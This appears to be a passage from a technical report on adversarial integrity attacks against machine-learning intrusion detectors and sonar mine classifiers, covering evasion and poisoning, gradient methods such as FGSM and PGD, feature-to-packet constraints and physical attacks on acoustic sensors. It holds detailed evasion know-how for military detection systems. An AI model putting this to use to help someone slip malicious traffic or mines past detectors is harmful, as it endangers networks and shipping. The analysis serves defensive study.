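# Integrity attacks on military AI for network intrusion detection and naval mine detection

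## How the two detectors work and what an integrity attack on them is

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks malicious. A mine-hunting system searches sonar images of the seabed for objects that might be naval mines. Both now often use a machine learning model to screen a very large number of items, nearly all harmless, for the very few that are dangerous. People then examine what the model flags.

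An integrity attack makes such a model give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing while the system keeps running. Usually the attacker wants the model to classify something dangerous as harmless. The operator's screen then looks the same as it would with no threat present, so the error is hard for the operator to notice.

### From packets to an alert

Computers send data across a network in packets, small blocks that each carry their sender's and receiver's addresses. A NIDS copies this traffic at a point where much of it passes and picks out the part that a person should examine.

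Signature-based detection compares traffic with written descriptions of known threats. Suricata, the de facto standard NIDS according to *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026), works this way. Each Suricata rule specifies a protocol, a direction of travel, the text or bytes to look for, and where to look for them. One of the paper's examples is a web page that exposes a server's configuration to outsiders. A good rule looks for the page's title in the server's response. A poorer rule looks for the page's usual name in the visitor's request, so it would miss the same page under another name and would also fire on requests that the server turns down. In the paper's study, students and working analysts wrote 3,146 valid rules for four scenarios. Experience made little difference to rule quality, and participants struggled to write rules that worked beyond the test traffic.

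Anomaly-based detection uses a model that learns a baseline of normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody has described yet. The baseline is only as clean as the period it comes from, as Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020) point out in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a paper from a working group on adversarial AI that spans the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies. If a computer is already full of viruses when training starts, the model learns to treat them as normal. Ahmad and Ahmed (2026) note in *BARS* that anomaly detectors also tend to raise more false alarms than supervised classifiers, which are trained on labelled examples of both attacks and ordinary traffic. However, someone has to supply the labelled attacks for a supervised classifier.

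Most learned detectors work on flows rather than raw packets. A flow is a record that summarises everything two endpoints exchange in one connection. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), which describes an open-source NIDS for organisations with few resources, gives a typical rule for grouping packets: they belong to the same flow if they share the same pair of addresses, the same pair of port numbers (which identify the programs at each end) and the same protocol. Software then turns each flow into a list of numbers, called features. The model receives only this list, and the set of all possible lists is the feature space.

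*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses 30 ordinary features of network traffic. Flow duration helps to separate a quick burst from a long-running connection. Packet counts that are much higher in one direction than the other often indicate scanning or flooding. The gaps between packets matter because automated attacks have different timing from human activity. These features measure things that accompanied malicious activity in past data, not malice itself, so an attacker who can change them without giving up the attack may be able to evade detection.

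The model computes a score from the features, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The choice of threshold depends on staffing as much as on mathematics. Ahmad and Ahmed calculate that on a network with 10 million benign flows a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them produces about 100,000 false alerts daily, far more than a typical security team can review. Raising the threshold reduces that number, but it also lets more real attacks through and makes it easier for a deliberate attacker to keep the score below it.

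Alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that monitors the network, where an analyst decides which of them to pursue. Sometimes a second model classifies the alerts first. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) describes a deep-learning model trained to classify alerts from the Suricata system at Tallinn University of Technology, where analysts named the features that make an alert significant. An attacker can then target either the detector or the second model, because an analyst may never look at an alert that the second model ranks as unimportant.

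### From a sonar survey to a destroyed mine

The National Research Council's *Offshore Countermine Warfare* (2001) lists the four functions of a mine hunt as detect, classify, identify and neutralise. All four depend on a survey. In one US Navy system, an uncrewed boat tows a sonar along planned tracks, and operators can review the recordings after the boat returns, according to *AN/AQS-20X Minehunting Sonar and Tow Vehicle (all variants)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E).

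Navies search with sound because water quickly absorbs radio waves and scatters light. A side-scan sonar sends pulses to the left and right of a moving vehicle and records the strength and arrival time of the echoes; later echoes come from farther away. Each pulse yields one thin line of the image, and the lines build up as the vehicle moves. DOSITS's *How is sound used to find objects on the ocean bottom?*, a page from an educational site on underwater sound, explains that an object's near side reflects a strong echo back to the sonar. The object also blocks sound from reaching the seabed behind it, so no echo returns from there. It usually appears in the image as a bright spot with a dark shadow stretching away from the sonar, though some displays reverse the colours.

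For a sonar at height *H* above a flat seabed and an object of height *h* at horizontal distance *R*, similar triangles give a shadow of length *hR* / (*H* − *h*). If the sonar is 10 metres above the seabed, an object half a metre high casts a shadow about 2.1 metres long at a distance of 40 metres, and twice as long at 80 metres. The same object therefore looks different when the sonar passes at a different distance, and a classifier has to recognise it in each case.

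Low-frequency sonar reaches farther but produces less detailed images (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024, *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics*). Synthetic aperture sonar avoids much of this trade-off by combining successive pings into one sharper image at long range. Both still pick up noise from the vehicle itself, other sonars, marine life and sound that bounces off the surface before it returns. Even a change of sonar brand can shift the data enough to cause a model to make errors.

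The next step is to find contacts, or things that stand out in the sonar data. John Femiani, a computer scientist at Miami University who works on mine detection, described the methods in Asia Times in 2026, after Iranian forces had laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Some programs look for a highlight paired with a shadow, some model the texture of the seabed and flag what departs from it, and some match the image against templates of known shapes. Automatic target recognition (ATR), the software that finds and classifies objects of interest in sensor data, then sorts the contacts into mine-like objects and harmless ones. A mine-like object is a contact that resembles a mine but that nobody has yet identified.

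Machine learning has changed most in classification. Early classifiers used features that engineers designed by hand, such as the geometry of highlight and shadow. *Mine-JEPA* (2026) traces the later shift to deep neural networks, which learn their own features from patches of the sonar image, often after initial training on ordinary photographs. Researchers use photographs partly because high-resolution sonar data is expensive to collect and label, as Femiani notes, and deep networks need representative examples.

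The seabed is full of objects that look like mines, which navies call nonmine minelike bottom objects. The National Research Council warns that hunting where there are too many of them is likely to be very slow. Commander Herman Lammers, director of NATO's mine warfare centre in Ostend, says in Marine Technology News' *Getting to the Bottom of the Navies' Mine Warfare Challenges* that every additional object adds time. Like the analyst's 100,000 false alerts, these objects create pressure to make the classifier flag fewer things.

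Identification means getting a close look with a diver or a camera. The US minehunting ships that the National Research Council described sent down a tethered vehicle with its own sonar to find the contact again, plus floodlights and a low-light television camera. If the contact was a mine, the vehicle placed an explosive charge near it to destroy it where it lay. This step may fail for a fully buried mine because, according to Lammers, the few sonars that penetrate the seabed allow classification but not identification. Navies can also sweep for mines, which does not depend on an image classifier. Sweeping means cutting mooring cables or setting mines off by imitating a ship's magnetic or acoustic signature.

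Dives and camera runs come after classification, so they mainly correct false alarms. If the classifier labels a rock mine-like, the inspection shows someone that it is a rock, but a mine labeled harmless is never inspected unless a person reviewing the recordings disagrees with the label. Review of the NIDS is similarly uneven because analysts work mainly from alerts. Attackers usually want to cause misses, which human review corrects far less well than false alarms in both systems.

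### Integrity, and three ways to get it wrong on purpose

Computer security traditionally distinguishes three properties that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, availability means that people can use the system when they need it, and integrity means that what the system does is correct. Stealing a navy's mine classifier breaks confidentiality, overloading a NIDS until it stops processing traffic breaks availability, and getting the classifier to label a mine as a rock breaks integrity.

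The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same scheme in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models. NIST (2025) defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a model perform against its intended objectives and produce predictions in line with the adversary's objectives. The taxonomy's other two categories are availability breakdown and privacy compromise. NIST uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because the field tends to use it for leaks of the model as well as personal data.

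Shipp and colleagues divide the attacker's aims in cyber defence more finely, by the kind of misclassification. In a targeted false negative, the attacker gets the model to class a malicious sample as benign. In a targeted false positive, the attacker gets it to flag something benign, in order to deny or degrade its valid answers. The remaining category covers misclassifications meant to trigger a reaction in a larger system that relies on the model. They give no examples, but these could include a false alert that makes a firewall cut off a legitimate partner, or a false mine detection that closes a shipping lane.

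These categories do not match NIST's exactly. A targeted false negative is clearly an integrity violation. A targeted false positive is harder to classify because each wrong answer violates integrity, but the purpose, as Shipp and colleagues describe it, is loss of availability. An attacker can use the same mechanism to cause a few well-placed false alarms or to flood analysts with more than they can handle. It seems most sensible to classify attacks by the attacker's goal, and to treat the flood as an availability attack carried out through wrong answers.

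NIST calls an attack targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong class the model outputs, and untargeted when any wrong class will do. The distinction disappears when a model has only two classes, malicious and benign, because a malicious item can only be misclassified as benign. It matters again when a model sorts contacts into several types of mine and several types of clutter. An untargeted attack on such a model might make it mistake one type of mine for another, which would count as a success in a laboratory but would not help the mine layer.

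### When the attacker acts, and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its input, for instance by changing the timing of packets. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the training data. Poisoning may distort what the model learns to treat as normal, which an attacker can do in small steps (the "boiling frog" method). It may also give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. NIST points out that a backdoor attacker needs control over both the training data, to plant the trigger, and the finished model's input, to present it.

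What an experiment can prove depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and training data. NIST acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but defends it as a way to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model's internals but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs. Attackers who cannot do even that can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, develop an attack against it and hope that the attack also works on the real model. Researchers call an attack's ability to work on a different model transferability.

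NIST calls attacks that fall between white-box and black-box "gray-box", and this category may be the most relevant for network detection. An attacker might know which features a detector computes without knowing the model that uses them. Flow duration, packet counts and timing appear often in published work, so a competent attacker could guess many of the features.

### Measuring a detector, and measuring an attack on it

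Recall is the share of dangerous items that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Accuracy is the share of all items that it classifies correctly, and it is almost useless as a measure of safety when dangerous items are rare. If a survey produces 1,000 contacts and exactly one is a mine, software that labels every contact harmless is 99.9% accurate but misses the mine.

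The attack success rate here is the share of malicious items detected before the attack that the model classes as harmless after it. The table applies these measures to a hypothetical day of network traffic with 10 million benign flows and 100 malicious ones. In the second row, an attacker has disguised all 100 malicious flows, and the detector now misses half of the 90 it caught before.

| Situation | Malicious flows caught | False alerts | Recall | Accuracy |
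|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, no attack | 90 of 100 | 100,000 | 90% | 99.000% |
| Same detector, attack success rate 50% | 45 of 100 | 100,000 | 45% | 98.999% |
| Software that never raises an alert | 0 of 100 | 0 | 0% | 99.999% |

The attack halves recall but changes accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A detector that never raised an alert would have the highest accuracy. Even without an attack, only about one alert in 1,100 is real, so analysts probably give each one little attention.

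The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. In the second row, 55 of the 100 malicious flows get through, but the detector was already missing 10 of them before the attack. Dividing by all 100 would count those 10 as successes for the attacker and give a rate of 55%, whereas the rate over the 90 flows previously detected is 50%. If the items missed before stay missed, recall under attack equals the old recall multiplied by one minus the latter rate, here 0.9 × 0.5. A high success rate against a detector that caught little to begin with therefore adds few missed items.

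Averages are also less useful when a single event could be catastrophic. Shipp and colleagues ask when risk in a field like cyber defence should be measured by a percentage and when by a single catastrophic event. A percentage seems fine for a port scan, which is one of thousands, but it is almost irrelevant for the one connection that carries stolen plans out of a headquarters, or the one mine in a channel.

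### One problem in two settings

As the numbers above show, both detectors look for rare targets, and a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. Both also face an opponent who adapts, which ordinary evaluation leaves out. Ahmad and Ahmed, for example, assume an attacker who sticks to known attack patterns and common tools, and they argue that this describes most of the malicious traffic that real systems meet. They may well be right, but a state that wants to get into a military network or close a strait has reason to study the detector and change its behaviour accordingly. Recall measured on earlier attacks does not show how well the detector would catch such an opponent.

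The settings differ most in how often the attacker can try. A network intruder can send a new version of the same traffic within seconds and with little effort. If a detector catches each attempt with 90% probability and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give the intruder a 90% chance that at least one goes unflagged. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that fails once tends to fail again. Each failure also leaves an alert that somebody might read, and because alerts go to the defender, the intruder may not learn which attempts went unflagged.

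A mine layer gets one attempt per mine and doesn't learn how a classifier scored it. They control only the physical object, not the sonar image, which the other side will record at a range and angle it chooses, perhaps more than once. But they can lay many mines and need only one to be missed. If a hunt finds each mine with 95% probability, again independently, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten, even when no one has tried to deceive the classifier.

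## Theory: why a detector can be fooled and what limits the attacker

To cause a miss, an attacker needs an input that still does harm but that the detector scores as harmless. Researchers usually treat finding one as an optimisation problem, because the mathematics used to train a model can then also be used to attack it. This approach explains fairly well why such inputs exist, but it is much less informative about whether an attacker can make one from real packets or a real object on the seabed.

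### The smallest change that works

In its simplest form the problem is:

minimise ‖*d*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *d*) = benign

Here *x* is the list of features that the detector computes from a malicious item, such as a flow's duration and packet counts. The detector *f* takes such a list and returns a label. The attacker chooses *d*, a list with one change per feature, so the detector receives *x* + *d* instead of *x*. The size of the change, ‖*d*‖, can be measured as straight-line distance or as the largest change to any single feature (the max norm).

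A detector's label stays "malicious" until it suddenly flips, so it doesn't show which changes to the input bring it closer to flipping. Attackers therefore work with the score behind the label. *NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) states the problem for network detection as minimising the sum of two terms, the size of the change multiplied by a constant and a loss that is large when the output is far from the label the attacker wants. The basic formula requires only that each rescaled feature stay between 0 and 1. Real traffic adds further constraints.

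The gradient lists the slope of the score for each feature. Each slope measures how fast the score rises when that feature increases slightly, so the attacker can work out which features to raise and which to lower. Training a neural network uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model's parameters and reduce error on fixed data, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the data to increase the error. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient exactly. Other attackers have to approximate it with a surrogate model or by querying the target repeatedly.

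The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

*d* = *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

*J* is the loss that training tries to minimize, *θ* is the model's parameters, *y* is the correct label, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps the direction of each slope but not its steepness, so every feature moves by the same amount *ε*, up or down, whichever increases the loss. This takes a single pass of computation. The method differs slightly from the first formula because it sets a maximum size for the change and looks for the most damaging change within that limit.

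Small changes can do so much damage because they add up. In a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and sums the results, the method moves the score by *εmn*, where *n* is the number of features and *m* is the average size of a weight. In an image with 40,000 pixels, the attacker can make 40,000 small changes that all move the score in the same direction, whereas random noise moves it both ways and mostly cancels out. For a linear classifier with two classes, the method finds the worst possible change within the budget. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a classifier of this kind that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

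They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly around any given input. This explanation is now doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption and found that an input and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack still works on deep networks, so this dispute matters less to a defender than the attacker's ability to find a harmful direction with little computation.

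The direction of a change to the input matters much more than its size. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested random changes and a white-box attack on a small neural network trained on a public set of network flows. Under the largest limit on the size of the changes, the network detected 96.7% of malicious flows after random changes, but only 22.0% after the white-box attack, which followed the gradient over ten steps.

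Some detectors have no useful gradient. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, so its score is flat almost everywhere, with sudden drops. An attacker can still search for those drops, sometimes exhaustively. Zaro used a solver to do this for two detectors, each combining at least a hundred trees, and allowed changes to 42 of the 82 features. When a typical feature could roughly double, the solver proved that no evasion existed for at least 99.8% of the malicious flows tested. When it could change about fivefold, the figure was still at least 98.8%. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed attack, which may only mean that the attacker searched badly, but it covers only the changes that the researcher allowed.

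### From a list of numbers to real traffic

An attacker outside the network cannot edit *x* directly but can change the packets from which the defender's software computes the features. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026), in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, describe this process for industrial networks, where the system groups packets into time windows, computes statistics for each window and passes them to the model. Delaying a packet slightly can move it into the next window and change the statistics of both windows.

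If *z* is the real object and *φ* is the process that turns it into features, then *x* = *φ*(*z*). This process usually has no inverse, because many packet sequences produce the same list of features and some lists correspond to no packet sequence. Knowing the ideal *d* therefore doesn't tell the attacker what to send.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of this difficulty. The account was developed mainly for malicious software but applies to any real object, and it describes four constraints on the attacker.

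The first is the set of available transformations, meaning the changes the attacker can make. A network intruder can pad or delay their own packets but cannot directly rewrite the server's replies.

An altered object must also preserve its semantics, which here means it must still do its job. *A Novel Perturb-ability Score* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2024) gives the example of the destination address. An attacker can easily change the address, and with it the corresponding feature, but the traffic then goes to the wrong machine.

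Robustness to preprocessing means the attacker's change must survive whatever the defender does to the data before the model receives it. Pierazzi and colleagues mention image compression and the removal of unused code from programs as examples. On a network, a device that evened out the gaps between packets would undo an attack that relied on timing.

Finally, the object has to be plausible to a person who inspects it. This is the hardest constraint to formalise, and researchers often have to ask people whether an object looks plausible. How much it limits the attacker also depends on whether anyone will look. In a NIDS, an analyst may never examine a flow that raised no alert, so an attacker may be able to make large, odd-looking changes that would be obvious in a photograph.

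Meeting these constraints usually changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as *η*, so that the altered object *z*′ has the features

*φ*(*z*′) = *x* + *d* + *η*

Padding one packet to raise the maximum packet length also raises the total byte count and the average length. Such side effects do not follow the gradient, so they may help or hurt the attacker, who often has to make the change and measure the result to find out what they are.

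Pierazzi and colleagues prove that whenever an altered real object evades the detector, a successful change in feature space also exists, namely the change in that object's features. They also prove that a successful change in feature space guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can produce every permitted combination of feature values through some valid change to the object. An attacker who can edit each pixel of a digital image nearly meets this condition, but one who sends packets does not.

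### A worked example

Suppose that a detector uses three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, none of which can be negative, and raises an alert when

0.5*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.8*c* − 1.0 > 0

A malicious flow has *a* = *b* = *c* = 1. Its score is 0.6, so the detector raises an alert, and the attacker has to bring the score down to zero.

The gradient of a linear score is its weights, here (0.5, 0.3, 0.8). The smallest change that brings the score to zero is in the direction opposite the gradient, and its length is the score divided by the length of the gradient, 0.6 / √(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.8²) = 0.61. Feature *c* changes the most because it has the largest weight. The fast gradient sign method lowers all three features by the same amount, *ε*. Since the weights add up to 1.6, the score reaches zero when *ε* = 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375.

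Now suppose the receiving machine sets *c*, as it would if *c* measured the size of the server's replies. The attacker can then change only *a* and *b*, and the shortest move becomes 0.6 / √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 1.03. Evasion is still possible, but *a* must fall to about 0.12.

Suppose also that the attack stops working if *a* falls below 0.8, perhaps because *a* measures how much data the intruder has to send. With *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 1, the score is 0.2 + 0.3*b*. To bring the score down to 0, *b* would have to be about −0.67, which is impossible, so no evasion exists.

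| What the attacker can change | Shortest evading move | Resulting *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| All three features | 0.61 | 0.69, 0.82, 0.51 |
| *a* and *b* only | 1.03 | 0.12, 0.47, 1 |
| *a* and *b* only, with *a* at least 0.8 | None | None |

The detector is the same in all three rows. An experimenter who edits features freely would report that it is easy to evade, even though an attacker in the third row could never evade it. Side effects can also prevent evasion. If lowering *a* by one unit unavoidably raised *b* by two, the score would change by −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1, making detection slightly more likely.

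### How far feature-space results overstate the danger

*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out that some flow features are fixed functions of others. For example, the packet count and the byte count determine the bytes per packet. Changing these features independently gives a record that no real flow could produce, and Kumar and colleagues warn that ignoring such constraints risks overestimating how vulnerable detectors are. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) accordingly treats its feature-level evasions as a weakness of the model and does not claim that all of them correspond to traffic somebody could send.

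Impossible records are very common in these experiments. Zaro checked eight arithmetic relations that hold in every unaltered test flow, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. On average across the relations that involved a changed feature, between 74% and 93% of the altered flows broke the relation, depending on the attack and its budget.

When Zaro repeated the experiment and recalculated the dependent features after every step to keep the arithmetic consistent, most of the attacks still succeeded. For the small neural network under the strongest query-based attack, detection was 20.7% with the repair and 18.7% without it, which is within the variation between runs. Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier work by Sheatsley and colleagues in which network constraints did little to protect the model. So an inconsistent record is a flaw in the evidence, but it isn't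 necessarily why an attack succeeds. Consistent arithmetic is also a weak test of realism because, as Zaro acknowledges, it doesn't guarantee that a matching packet sequence exists, let alone one that still carries out the intrusion.

Feature-space experiments can also underestimate the attacker. Many of them allow only small changes, a convention from image research, where the changes are meant to escape human notice. Real attackers don't face that limit. Pierazzi and colleagues showed this by inserting code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. The inserted code never ran, but the classifier still counted it as features. They attacked a standard classifier and a version hardened to make attackers change more features. The hardened version did require more changes, but the attack evaded both classifiers with every app that the tool processed without a software error, usually in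 under two minutes per app. Measuring the attacker's effort by the number of changed features had made the defence seem stronger than it was.

A feature-space success rate is therefore an upper bound on the real one only if the experiment allows every change that a real attacker could make and the search finds an evasion whenever one exists. Few experiments meet both conditions. It still seems right to discount feature-space successes in general, because free access to the features is a generous assumption, but the theory gives no percentage to discount them by.

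### The same constraints on the seabed

Early research on attacks against image classifiers assumed that the attacker could feed data directly into the model. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) dropped that assumption by testing printed images photographed with a phone. It defined a destruction rate, the share of successful alterations that stop working after a transformation such as printing and photographing. Many of the alterations still worked in the photographs, although the researchers had not designed them to allow for the camera.

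A mine layer has even less control, because they do not record the sonar image. Their available transformations are limited to changing the object or its surroundings before the survey, without knowing when it will happen. The altered object must still work as a mine, which corresponds to preserved semantics. The change must also survive the filtering and image formation that turn echoes into a sonar image, and the result must look harmless to an operator who reviews the recording.

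Unlike someone editing an image, the mine layer can't change the bright echo and the shadow separately, because both come from the same object. The same alteration also has to work from every angle, on whatever seabed the object comes to rest on, and at every distance from the sonar, even though the shadow lengthens with distance.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, give a formal statement of this requirement, which they call expectation over transformation. In the notation used here, the attacker chooses an altered object *z*′ to

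maximise 𝔼[log *P*(harmless | *t*(*z*′))] − *λ* 𝔼[distance(*t*(*z*′), *t*(*z*))]

Each *t* is one set of viewing conditions, such as a distance, angle and noise level, and *t*(*z*′) is the resulting image. *P* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label the attacker wants. 𝔼 is the average over conditions drawn from a chosen distribution. The second term penalises objects that look very different from the original, and *λ* sets how heavily. In practice, the attacker samples some conditions at each step, computes the gradient for each and uses the average gradient to update the object.

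Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour 3D-printed objects. In 100 photographs of a turtle from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 and gave another wrong label in 16. For a baseball, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 59 of 100 photographs and another wrong label in 31. The combined figures, 98 and 90, are the closer comparison for a mine layer, who needs only a label other than "mine". The result doesn't carry over directly to mine detection, because sonar does not record colour and the researchers had full access to the classifier.

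The method has two further difficulties for a mine layer. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack meant to work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. A larger change makes it harder to keep the mine working and looking harmless. The attacker also has to guess the distribution of conditions. Modelling it exactly would require a perfect simulation of the physics, so Athalye and colleagues used an approximation, which worked well for printed objects under ordinary lighting. Whether a simulated seabed would be good enough would have to be tested.

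An altered object's average success rate across viewpoints can overstate its chance of escaping a survey with several passes. If the detector classifies the object as harmless from 80% of viewpoints, the object has about a 51% chance of escaping detection on all three of three independent passes. Passes from similar angles are not independent, so the defender gains most from looking from different directions.

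### Putting the physics into the optimisation

An attacker can include the physics of how a signal reaches the sensor directly in the optimisation, because the physical laws are fixed even when viewing conditions are random. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin, 2024), from the US Naval Postgraduate School, does this for underwater sound. It distinguishes logical access, where the attacker edits the classifier's input, from physical access, where the attacker can only influence the environment around the sensor.

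In their simulation, a submarine tries to pass a listening device. A separate sound source near the submarine emits an interfering signal, and the attacker chooses that signal. The sound spreads according to the wave equation:

∂²*u*/∂*t*² = *c*²∇²*u* + *q*

Here *u* is the sound pressure at each point and time, *c* is now the speed of sound in water, and *q* contains the two sources. The term ∇²*u* describes how the pressure at a point differs from the pressure around it, and this difference makes the wave spread. The listening device converts the pressure it receives into a spectrogram, an image of how the sound's frequencies change over time, and a neural network classifies the image.

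The wave equation is a constraint on the optimisation. The attacker can choose the signal at the source but not the spectrogram, because the equation determines what reaches the device. A second constraint limits the signal to frequencies that a real loudspeaker could emit. To improve the signal, the attacker calculates how the network's error changes with the spectrogram, how the spectrogram changes with the pressure at the device and how that pressure changes with the signal, then multiplies these derivatives together.

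Without interference, the three networks tested were between 95.9% and 97.8% accurate. With interference, two of them got every case wrong and the third got one right out of 800. These figures cover errors in both directions, because the researchers also attacked harmless sounds to make them look malicious. In one example, the interfering signal was about a tenth as strong as the submarine's, and the network's confidence that the sound was malicious fell from 99% to 0.01%.

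The study makes it hard to argue that physics alone protects a classifier, but its setup was far from a real attack. The sounds were pure tones, and the network only had to separate low ones from high ones. All positions were fixed and known, the water had no surface or seabed, and the attacker knew the network completely. The researchers also computed a separate signal for each recording and left open whether one signal could work regardless of the background noise, which a real attacker could not know in advance.

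The calculation is harder for mine detection. Because sounds from two sources add together, Bassett and colleagues could solve the wave equation once and reuse the solution for every candidate signal, which made each evaluation 60 to 140 times faster. A mine's image comes from the sonar pulse it scatters, and changing the object changes how it scatters, so an attacker would generally need a new solution for each candidate. The shortcut also requires a stationary sensor, but a mine-hunting sonar moves. Neither obstacle makes the optimisation impossible, and researchers have posed a related problem for radar by adding reflecting objects to a scene.

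### How large is the feasible set?

The feasible set contains every version of the object that satisfies all the constraints. If even one of these versions falls on the harmless side of the detector's boundary, an evasion exists. For a real system, we can't work out the size of this set from theory, because nobody can write down all the constraints. Pierazzi and colleagues make the same point about software, where no formula captures everything that keeps a program working and plausible.

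For network traffic, the closest thing to a measurement of the attacker's limits is a count of the features that are hardest to change. elShehaby and Matrawy score each feature from 0 to 1 according to how easily an attacker could change it without breaking the traffic or the attack. A feature scores zero if, for example, it identifies the protocol or depends only on the other machine's replies. In two public datasets, 53% and 43% of the features scored zero. Those totals include addresses and record identifiers. Researchers normally remove some of these before training, so the share of zero-scoring features among those a model uses may be lower.

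The number of features an attacker controls is also a poor guide to whether an evasion exists. In the worked example, an attacker who controlled only *c* could succeed by lowering it to 0.25, while one who controlled both *a* and *b* failed because *a* had to stay above 0.8. An attacker may also have some indirect control over features that the receiving machine sets, because a server's replies depend partly on what the intruder requests.

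Exact search doesn't remove the problem, because somebody has to choose the limits of the search. If the limits are too tight, the proof misses real evasions outside them, and if they are too loose, the search finds evasions that nobody could carry out. With *c* fixed in the worked example, the attacker can succeed only if the attack still works when *a* is 0.4 or less. Studying the detector gives that threshold, but finding out whether an attack works in that range requires trying it. For a mine, that means testing a real object with a real sonar on a real seabed.

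## Laboratory experiments that alter the features of network traffic

Most published attacks on learned intrusion detectors change the feature values that describe network traffic, not the packets themselves. A researcher takes a public dataset of flows labeled "benign" or "malicious", trains a detector on most of it and keeps the rest for testing. An algorithm then changes the feature values of the malicious test flows, and the researcher counts how many of them the detector now labels benign. The whole experiment runs on one computer, so a single study can try many attacks on many detectors.

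Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian, at West Point, published an early experiment of this kind in 2020. They used a genetic algorithm, a particle swarm search and a generative neural network to produce altered flows, which caused high error rates in eleven kinds of detector. Later researchers have mostly switched to gradient attacks but kept the experimental design.

### The datasets

The oldest datasets still in use are KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD, which derive from traffic that a US laboratory simulated in 1998. Tavallaee and colleagues found in 2009 that about three quarters of the KDD records were duplicates, and they made NSL-KDD by removing them. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rejects both datasets because they lack current kinds of traffic and attack.

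The newer datasets also come mostly from test networks. UNSW-NB15 was made with a commercial traffic generator that mixes realistic background traffic with synthetic attacks. Researchers staged the attacks in CICIDS2017 and CICIDS2018. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen reported in 2021 that CICIDS2017 contains errors both in the assembly of packets into flows and in the labelling of those flows. If a harmless flow is wrongly labelled "malicious", these experiments count moving it across the detector's boundary as an evasion, although nothing dangerous got through.

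The proportions of malicious and benign traffic are also unrealistic. The UNSW-NB15 training set has 119,341 malicious flows and only 56,000 benign ones, whereas nearly all traffic on a real network is benign. A detector can be 95% accurate on such data and still raise far too many false alerts to be usable. Rare attacks, by contrast, can have too few examples. ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, has over 1.2 million flows but only about five examples of ARP spoofing attacks, so a test set may contain just one.

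Some datasets also include columns that reveal the label. Researchers usually stage different attacks at different times, so a model trained with timestamps can learn when the attacks took place instead of how to recognize them. Kumar and colleagues removed timestamps, addresses and record identifiers before training, but not all researchers do.

### Attacks that may change every feature

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), which Bastian co-wrote, compares three detectors on ACI-IoT-2023. The first is a neural network that the paper calls convolutional, although it consists of six fully connected layers. The second is an LSTM, a network designed for sequences, though it receives each flow here as a single step. The third is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the label.

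The researchers used the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller gradient steps and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds the limit on the total change. They had white-box access to the two neural networks. A random forest has no gradient, so they tested it on the flows they had altered to fool the first network.

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Smallest limit, one step | Smallest limit, 40 steps | Largest limit, 40 steps |
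|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer network | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

The smallest limit on the changes is a hundredth of each feature's standard deviation. The paper attributes the forest's collapse in performance to its thresholds, because a slight change in one feature can send a flow down a different branch of a tree. It recommends the first network for systems that face attackers.

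I don't think the evidence supports such a general recommendation.

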